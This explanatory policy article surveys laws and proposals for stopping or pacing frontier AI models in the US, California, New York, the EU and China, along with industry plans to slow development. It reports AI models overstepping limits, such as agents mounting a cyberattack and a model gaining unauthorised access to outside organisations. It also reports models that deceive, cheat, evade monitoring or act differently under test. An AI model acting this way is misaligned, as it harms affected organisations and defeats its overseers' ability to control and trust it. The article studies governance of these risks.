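One proposal would let the state slow research by capping recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. Newsroom America reported that Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, praised the report and described this proposal as a ban. The governor's office calls it a power to impose a cap, which could range from a mild limit to a complete halt, depending on how legislators write it.

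In the week of the report, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. Such a lawsuit can make a company pay for damage it has already done, but an emergency order could stop an attack in progress.

### Where the proposals stand

| Proposal | Must the developer be able to stop its model? | Could the government order a stop? | Position in early December 2026 |
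|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Yes, from before training begins | Only by asking a court | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | No specific duty | No separate emergency power | Not law |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Yes, if the company and system meet the tests | Yes, after a covered incident | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| California recommendations, November 2026 | Yes, and it must demonstrate this | Yes, in an emergency | Not yet law |

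The Senate has not made reviews of AI models compulsory either. An attempt to pass a bill requiring them failed on 29 September 2026, the day six companies signed the voluntary Accord.

Lieu wants Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before its term ends in early January, when bills that have not become law lapse. Broadband Breakfast reported in late November that he thought this "can be done in a lame duck session", meaning the weeks between an election and the new Congress. If it fails, he can reintroduce it from a stronger position, because House Democrats elected him caucus chair on 18 November and will control the House from January. He would still need the Senate to pass the bill. He would also need the signature of a president who has praised the companies' "self-policing", unless Congress could override a veto.

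California may move faster. Legislators could propose new bills from 7 December. Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to work quickly with them on incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". AVERI, a non-profit that works on outside audits of AI, urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers before then.

Congress could limit what California does through the FRONTIER Act. As introduced, the bill bars new state obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but not shutdown orders. California might therefore keep a power to stop a dangerous model while losing the audits and 48-hour reports it would use to decide when to exercise that power. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, issued a summary on 19 November that would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal one, but Broadband Breakfast noted that no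 revised bill had followed. Lieu also says he would reject federal standards that act as a ceiling on state law.

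## What the laws in force require

The European Union and China have laws that let officials order an AI service off the market. California's and New York's laws on frontier models require companies to publish safety plans and report accidents, but they don't give officials the power to stop a model. New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

### The European stop button

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by what people use them for. Its high-risk list includes systems that screen job applicants, mark exams or help decide who gets public benefits. It also includes safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas and electricity.

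The developer of such a system must design it so that people can oversee it while it runs. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseer must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output, and to interrupt the system through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The system must then halt in a safe state. In a waterworks, the safe state might be manual control of the pumps, since a system that froze with a valve open could cause a flood.

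The developer can build the control into the system or specify measures for the business that uses it. That business must suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. National authorities can also order a dangerous system off the market.

The stop-button requirement in Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes close to what Brad Smith of Microsoft proposed in 2023. It covers much of the same infrastructure, and the developer provides the brake for the operator to use. But it does not include a second brake at the data centre, and Article 14 does not require anyone to test the button regularly. It also leaves out most chatbots and coding agents, because their ordinary uses are not on the high-risk list.

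The duty does not apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed it. That regulation came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as elevators and toys.

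Even then, systems already on the market will be exempt from the duty unless their design changes significantly, though the exemption is only temporary for systems intended for public authorities. A company that launches a hiring system in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it without a stop button.

### Taking a general-purpose model off the European market

General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and agents, come under separate rules that the European Commission enforces through its AI Office. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. Developers have had to follow the rules since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. The July amendments did not change that date.

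Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes powers that escalate from demanding information to examining the model to requesting action. The European Commission's *Article 93* says the Commission can ask a developer to follow the rules, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or to limit a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The AI Act's definitions for AI systems suggest that withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also disables the product for customers who already have it.

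The Commission may make such a request where it is "necessary and appropriate". It could act on test results alone because it does not have to wait for an incident, unlike the homeland security secretary under the AI Kill Switch Act.

Suppose that in January 2027 the AI Office suspects that a model on sale in Europe can carry out cyberattacks on its own. The Office asks the developer for test results and then for access to the model. If the Office's own evaluation confirms the suspicion, it can open what the Act calls a structured dialogue. The developer might offer to disable the model's hacking ability, and the Commission could accept the offer and make it legally binding. If the offer is too weak, the Commission can request that the developer withdraw the model.

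The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine for ignoring a request at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. The AI Kill Switch Act's top penalty of $20 million a day would take 75 days to reach the same amount.

Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it a hearing, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Article 93 does not let the Commission issue an emergency order that takes effect in the meantime, so a developer willing to risk the fine could keep the model on sale while the case continued.

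The power also applies only within the European market. A developer could withdraw a model from Europe and keep running it for customers everywhere else. If a developer uses a model only internally, there may be nothing on the market to withdraw.

### What the Commission has done with its powers

*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical dialogues with developers the Commission's "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Most of the relevant developers have signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary document that explains how to meet the Act's duties.

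The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in Europe, had found the Office very cooperative until then. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

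In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, disclosed that the Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated this as the first test of the rules. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which retells the Euronews report, the questions concerned the Hugging Face attack and a separate episode in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents about the incidents, but the Office had found the documents insufficient. The Office could require answers and fine a company for refusing or misleading it, which no American regulator could do under a law on frontier models.

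Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. According to a New York Times report summarised by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, it is unclear whether the Hugging Face attack is covered, because the Act largely exempts research and testing before release. The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar gap. The Commission may have a stronger argument about GPT-5.6 Sol than about the other model involved, which was unreleased. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in Europe, the pre-release exemption would not obviously apply.

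Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could begin in December. As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and had not publicly asked anyone to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In late November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that civil society groups had been urging EU leaders to back full enforcement.

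The Commission may also have too few people to do the work. The Next Web reported that the enforcement unit had 36 people when the powers took effect. Parekh notes that the 60 members of the scientific panel that advises on frontier models were appointed only in June.

### California's SB 53

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI.

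California's AI transparency law for frontier models omits the earlier bill's shutdown duty and compulsory testing. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* compares the two bills and lists "No kill switch requirement" among the changes.

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties apply only to large developers, defined as those with over $500 million in annual revenue. A large developer must publish a safety framework and issue a transparency report on each new frontier model. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of how it assesses catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. This requirement covers systems that nobody outside the company can buy, but the summaries are confidential.

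The law provides an indirect brake by requiring a large developer to follow the framework it publishes. The attorney general can seek a penalty if it does not. If the framework promises to hold back a model until certain safeguards are ready, releasing the model early would break the law. The developer can still rewrite the framework, including that promise, as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons within 30 days.

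ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in under 11 minutes. A lawsuit would also bring bad publicity, which may worry such a company more than the penalty.

#### What counts as an incident

A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the statute, loss of control counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. ZwillGen's summary omits this limit, describing the incidents as model behaviour that causes or materially risks death, serious injury or loss of control.

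A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and began in a test. This helps explain why OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose it and why Newsom later asked about adding loss-of-control events to the list. Mills points out that a broad definition could bury serious events in trivial reports, while a narrow one would miss early signs of danger.

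California added two laws in September 2026. Mills reports that SB 813 created a system for certifying independent verification organisations, and that AB 1405 created a state register of AI auditors and set standards for their independence. According to Mills, no US law, including these two, requires an emergency shutoff that outsiders can test.

### New York's RAISE Act

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to a brake. It would have forbidden developers to deploy a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after agreeing on changes with legislators. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without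 adequate specificity".

The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the original version covered models above both a computing threshold and a training cost of $100 million. The final version has California's two tiers, with the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. It applies to models developed, deployed or operating in New York, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so it can cover developers based in California.

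New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, as Davis Polk notes, adhere to it. They must report an incident within 72 hours, whereas California ordinarily allows 15 days. Pozza, Scott and White treat this as one of the main differences between the two laws. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, although Hochul's December 2025 announcement mentioned $3 million for repeat violations.

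New York has also given its Department of Financial Services broad powers to write and enforce rules. The department could ask for more detailed reports without waiting for the legislature. This may keep the law up to date, but the RAISE Act gives the department no power to order a shutdown.

### Federal attempts to override the states

A federal statute can override, or pre-empt, state laws on the same subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Republican lawmakers made another attempt that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), which also failed.

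President Trump then acted without Congress, issuing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the order told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. An executive order can direct federal officials but cannot repeal a state law, so its effect on state laws depends on the federal government winning those cases or on states giving way.

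In May 2026, Colorado's governor signed a milder replacement for the state's 2024 AI Act. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the original law, but no court had ruled yet. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may not have been the only reason for the change, since Colorado had already postponed the original law in 2025.

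In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the agency has no authority to override state law.

In June 2026 the White House also offered to support federal laws on online safety and age verification in return for blocking state AI laws, according to Stan's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (2026). That month, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who introduced the FRONTIER Act seven weeks later. Meanwhile, states kept passing AI laws, as ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported.

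As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and Congress has not settled how far the FRONTIER Act would limit state law. Parekh reported in September that the chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee did not expect a vote on AI legislation until 2027. Democrats will control the House by then, so it will be less likely to pass a broad override.

### China's power to suspend a service

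China can stop a service more directly than Europe can. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services have been in force since 15 August 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies.

Regulators first punish a violation under existing laws, including those on cybersecurity, data and personal information. If those laws set no penalty for it, regulators can issue a warning or public criticism and order the provider to correct the problem by a deadline. If the provider refuses, or the violation is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. If a service from abroad breaks the rules, the internet regulator can have other agencies take technical measures against it, which in practice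 can mean blocking access.

A breach of the content rules can be enough for officials to halt a service, even without proof that the model is out of control. A chatbot that produces politically forbidden text could therefore be halted even if it posed no physical danger. The measures also require providers to stop generating illegal content when they find it.

But the measures exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. This power would not cover a Chinese laboratory that lost control of an unreleased model, although regulators might have other powers.

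### The laws compared

| Law | Scope | Trigger for a stop | Who can stop a model | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14, from December 2027 | High-risk systems | The overseer's judgement | Staff of the business using the system | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 93, since August 2026 | General-purpose models on the EU market | The Commission finds it necessary and appropriate | The developer, at the Commission's request | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
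| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Models above 10²⁶ operations; main duties above $500 million in revenue | None | No official | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same thresholds as California | None | No official | $1 million for a first violation |
| China's Interim Measures, since August 2023 | Generative AI services for the public in mainland China | A serious violation, or refusal to correct one | The provider, on a regulator's order | No fine of their own; other laws set fines |

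### What legislators expected from disclosure

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) quotes California legislators' concern about "catastrophic risks from both malicious uses and malfunctions", including loss of control. The legislators chose to require disclosure partly because Governor Newsom's expert group had recommended it after he vetoed SB 1047.

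Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* explains the reasoning behind SB 53, which is to start with transparency, gather evidence, and regulate later without freezing a valuable technology. If companies have to publish their safety plans, outsiders can compare the plans with what the companies do. The state learns from incident reports which failures happen, and protected whistleblowers can correct a report that leaves something out. The California Legislature's analysis lists the bill's sponsors as Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, all advocacy groups that wanted more oversight of AI.

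Newsom returned to the idea of a shutdown power less than nine months after SB 53 took effect, so California moved from disclosure towards stronger rules, as the law's supporters had hoped. But the evidence that influenced the debate, above all about the July attack, came largely from voluntary announcements. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, and the state's first annual summary of those reports is not due until 2027, so Newsom's advisers had to write their recommendations without it.

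Critics also object that the companies supply nearly all the information themselves. Under SB 53, a developer writes its own framework and assesses its own risks. Mills calls this problem "self-attestation", and the state's new certification system may eventually reduce it. Even with better information, an official who received a 24-hour report of imminent danger could warn the public, call the police or telephone the developer, but SB 53 would not let that official order the developer to stop the model.

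## The case for slowing all leading developers together

Officials in Brussels or Beijing can take one company's model off their own market, but every other developer carries on. Some researchers and company leaders think the pace of the whole field is the greater danger. If AI grows more capable faster than people learn to control it, they argue, stopping one careless company will not prevent an accident at another. They want the leading developers to slow down together, starting with the American ones and later, if possible, including China's.

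### Why the pace matters

In July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other AI companies signed an open letter on pacing the frontier. Its central point was that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei developed this idea into a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

Amodei's main worry is recursive self-improvement, in which each better AI model speeds up work on the next one. He uses the term even when people still share the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates, using ratings from the company's own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Safety research may not keep up as development speeds up.

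The Hugging Face attack also alarmed him. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could hijack enough computers to take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That forecast is his own judgement, but he has firmer evidence that the problem goes beyond OpenAI, because Anthropic and others have had similar, milder incidents. If the fault lies in methods that all the companies share, a brake on only one of them will not fix it.

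Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when campaigners first called for one, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Today's models deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can now study these behaviors. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

### Amodei's proposals

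His plan has three steps, which the companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives outside experts roughly the same access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices, inspect its training methods and report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of these agreements could break antitrust law, so they would need government support.
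3. **Global coordination.** The United States and its allies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) describes four possible levels of the global agreement. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. The next would require tests before release, and the third would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. The hardest would substantially slow all AI development. Amodei compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent.

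On 30 November he proposed a law that would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Parekh reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the September essay, though they did not all endorse the same things. Altman promised to bring in embedded evaluators too. Huamani and Chan report that he welcomed federal safety standards but saw no need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption. He added that pacing does not mean stopping. Hassabis approved of the direction but thought parts of the plan needed more work. Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed independent evaluators and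 warned against leaving control to "a handful of entities".

Others suspect the companies' motives. Forsdick (2026) reports in *‘Our industry sees the risks and is concerned’* that France's finance minister, Roland Lescure, saw "self-interest" in market leaders asking everyone else to slow down. The French developer Mistral accused the American companies of using fear to strengthen their market position. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a few companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

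This criticism is stronger against some of the proposals than others. A waiting period for the most advanced models would mainly burden the companies that build them, but common standards written by the leading developers could easily suit those developers' own methods and budgets.

### How much time a waiting period would buy

The waiting period would probably gain much less time than Amodei wants. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested it in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays add up because the wait applies to each new AI model, but researchers can keep using the previous one, which is only slightly worse.

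Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project reached similar results in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next pretraining run, the first and longest stage of training, would delay it by only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research continues. Both analyses use the same forecasting model, so neither independently confirms the other. Lifland also stresses that the uncertainty is large.

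### Calls to stop instead

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would go much further than Amodei's plan by banning superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development. His plan would let companies keep training new models, but more slowly. In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose AI's benefits.

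Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. Olle Häggström argues more bluntly for stopping in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), comparing AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He writes that Amodei's 14 days would slow the car to about 85.

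Much of this disagreement is about how long safety research needs. Amodei thinks a year or two would help a great deal, while Lifland expects it to take many years before anyone can make superintelligent AI safe with high confidence. Nobody has good evidence for either figure, but a 60-day wait is much shorter than even Amodei's estimate.

### Why neither of two rivals slows alone

The companies could slow down tomorrow without anyone's permission. A simple game shows why they might not, even if they all want to. Two firms each choose whether to slow or race. The numbers are made up and show how much each outcome is worth to a firm per month, counting both its profits and its share of the danger:

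| | Firm B slows | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A slows** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **Firm A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B slows, A earns 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A earns 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and B is in the same position. So both race and earn 1 each, though they could have earned 3 each by slowing together.

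Racing gains a firm 1 a month in either case, so slowing becomes the better choice once the expected penalty for racing exceeds 1. The penalty itself has to exceed 2 if inspectors catch only half of all cheating, or about 1.1 if they catch 90%.

Inspection can help even without a fine, because a firm that catches its rival cheating can start racing again. A firm that keeps the agreement for a year earns 36. A firm that cheats for eight months before its rival notices also earns 36 over the year (8 × 4, then 4 × 1), so cheating earns more only if it stays hidden for more than eight months.

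This calculation could fail if recursive self-improvement made a short lead extremely valuable. If racing alone were worth 30 a month instead of 4, a firm that cheated for a single month would earn 41 over the year, even if both firms raced for the other eleven months. Inspectors would then have to catch cheating within weeks.

Fear of a disaster makes racing less attractive. If a firm valued racing alone at 2 because it thought the risk outweighed the profit, it would slow down whenever it trusted the other to do the same. Reliable information might then be enough to get both to slow down. Altman's view that the companies need not wait for a law makes more sense in this version of the game. But there are more than two developers, and one that still prefers to race can lead the others to start racing again.

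### Checking that everyone has slowed

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen propose a way to check that AI developers are slowing down. Companies would limit the share of their computing power that goes into making AI more capable. In one of their examples, that share falls from 66% to 20%, while 51% goes to serving customers. A company could earn money with the chips it moves from research to customers, which would make slowing down cheaper.

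Each company would log every job on its chips, recording who ran it, when, on what hardware and with which data. Staff and AI classifiers would sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that do not. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from the second group. An outside auditor would verify the figures. Dean and Larsen suggest starting with the safety frameworks that California law already requires, because a company could face a penalty for a false report there.

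The obvious ways to cheat are to rent chips elsewhere or to label capability research as safety research. Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but think extra checks could keep the error to about 6%. Because the line between the two kinds of research is blurry, they would count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety. This rule is strict, but it gives developers fewer excuses.

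Embedded evaluators could look for the same tricks from inside, but rivals would still have to trust evidence they cannot see. METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove details that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Any joint slowdown would face the same problem, since the best proof that a company has slowed down may reveal how it makes progress.

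### The lead over Chinese and open-weight models

The most common objection to a slowdown is that China would overtake the United States. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The research group Epoch AI put open-weight models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

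These figures limit how much the Americans can delay their own progress before China catches up. If the leader drops to half speed while a follower three months behind keeps its pace, the follower catches up after six months, by which time the leader has delayed its progress by three. With a seven-month lead, the follower takes 14 months to catch up and the delay is seven. A leader that slows alone can delay its progress only by the length of its lead before it is caught, whether it slows a little for a long time or stops at once. Delaying progress by a year or two would require China's cooperation or a much longer lead.

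The lead may be longer than these comparisons suggest, because they leave out unreleased models. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 in November on the company's version of a general capability index, while its best public model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. Chinese developers may also be holding back stronger models. If the leaders slowed, followers that learn from their published work or copy their models' answers would also slow somewhat.

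Governments can also try to lengthen the lead. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei supports three bills on chip controls and thinks the Americans are far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. That is plausible for a delay of a few months. No delay would affect the open-weight models already in circulation.

### What the talks have produced

In China's first public response, White reports, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused the American companies of "fearmongering". But Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, warned that AI could threaten the Communist Party, so the Chinese government has its own reasons to want control over the technology.

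After a summit in September, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China's account said AI should stay "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026), no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

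An incident channel could help if an AI system escaped across a border. But neither government has announced a limit on the pace of development, or even a ban on a few dangerous uses, which Amodei considers the easiest kind of deal.

The United Nations has involved far more countries but produced even fewer binding commitments. In July, 170 countries met in Geneva for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), Rebecca Finlay and Paula Bogantes Zamora report some agreement on how to govern AI and ask for a formal link between the UN's scientific panel and the diplomats before the dialogue continues next May. Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September. Two months later, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026), Secretary-General António Guterres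 asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, but they are not required to meet that deadline.

Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Huamani and Chan that the cooperation needed for a slowdown is "highly unrealistic" in today's world. Events since September mostly support her view, although three months is very little time for an arms-control negotiation.

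### Why training compute is a weak trigger

Any agreement has to define which models it covers. California, New York and the proposed FRONTIER Act all use a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. Legislators like this threshold because a developer can estimate how many operations a model will need before training begins, and nobody has to interpret a test.

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would therefore miss several of the models it was meant to catch.

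The reason is that training is becoming more efficient. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, if training a model takes 10²⁶ operations today, training an equally capable one would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a company might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in a single training run.

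Since June, Anthropic has asked for a lower threshold of 10²⁵, which the EU already uses. On the same estimate, efficiency gains would offset that tenfold cut in about 15 months. Trump's former adviser David Sacks objects that the lower threshold would burden small developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he puts leading models at roughly 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times higher. Kaplan's disclosure shows that his figure is far too high for most of Anthropic's models, though its largest may have used more than 10²⁶. Sacks's concern about start-ups is still valid, since every cut in the threshold brings in more companies that are far from the frontier.

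Low training costs also make treaties harder to enforce. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum user points out that many proposed agreements rely on inspectors watching the big data centres. If a smaller, unwatched cluster can train a dangerous model, the inspectors may miss it.

Compute is still useful for measuring a company's research as a whole. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need huge amounts of it for experiments and for generating training data. That favours Dean and Larsen's cap on total research compute over a limit on any one training run.

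### What a capability trigger would need

The alternative is to act when a model can do certain things, however it was trained. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an early indicator in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next piece of text, and the loss, which can also be expressed as perplexity, measures how badly it predicts. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on the loss and other measurements, and not to cross them until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Altman hopes the field can agree on such limits.

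There would be little time to negotiate common limits on training. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting new transformative abilities when OpenAI's pretraining loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. An internal OpenAI model had reached 0.732 in November. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss had been falling by about 0.156 a year since February, seven times faster than before. At that rate, going from 0.732 to 0.70 would take about two and a half months.

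Kaplan considers the loss a good early warning but a poor basis for a limit. The loss doesn't reflect what a model learns later through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss (0.876) than its o3 (0.902), but o3 was more capable, scoring 149 on Anthropic's index against GPT-4.5's 137. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

A developer could also make its loss look worse with almost no effect on sales, since customers don't pay for a low loss. It could hardly lower its score on an index of useful abilities without making its product worse. Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat.

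Companies also can't directly compare their models' losses. Davidmanheim explains that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per piece. For example, if two models make the same total error of 12 on a paragraph, but one splits it into 12 pieces and the other into 16, their losses per piece are 1 and 0.75. Measuring the error per character would remove this difference, but the developers would also have to use the same test text, and a neutral body would have to keep that text out of their training data.

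Kaplan would combine the loss with a capability index, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Evaluators would have to run these tests on unreleased models before a company uses those models to work on the next generation, and a waiting period would give them time. Evaluators would also have to allow for models that recognise a test and behave differently during it.

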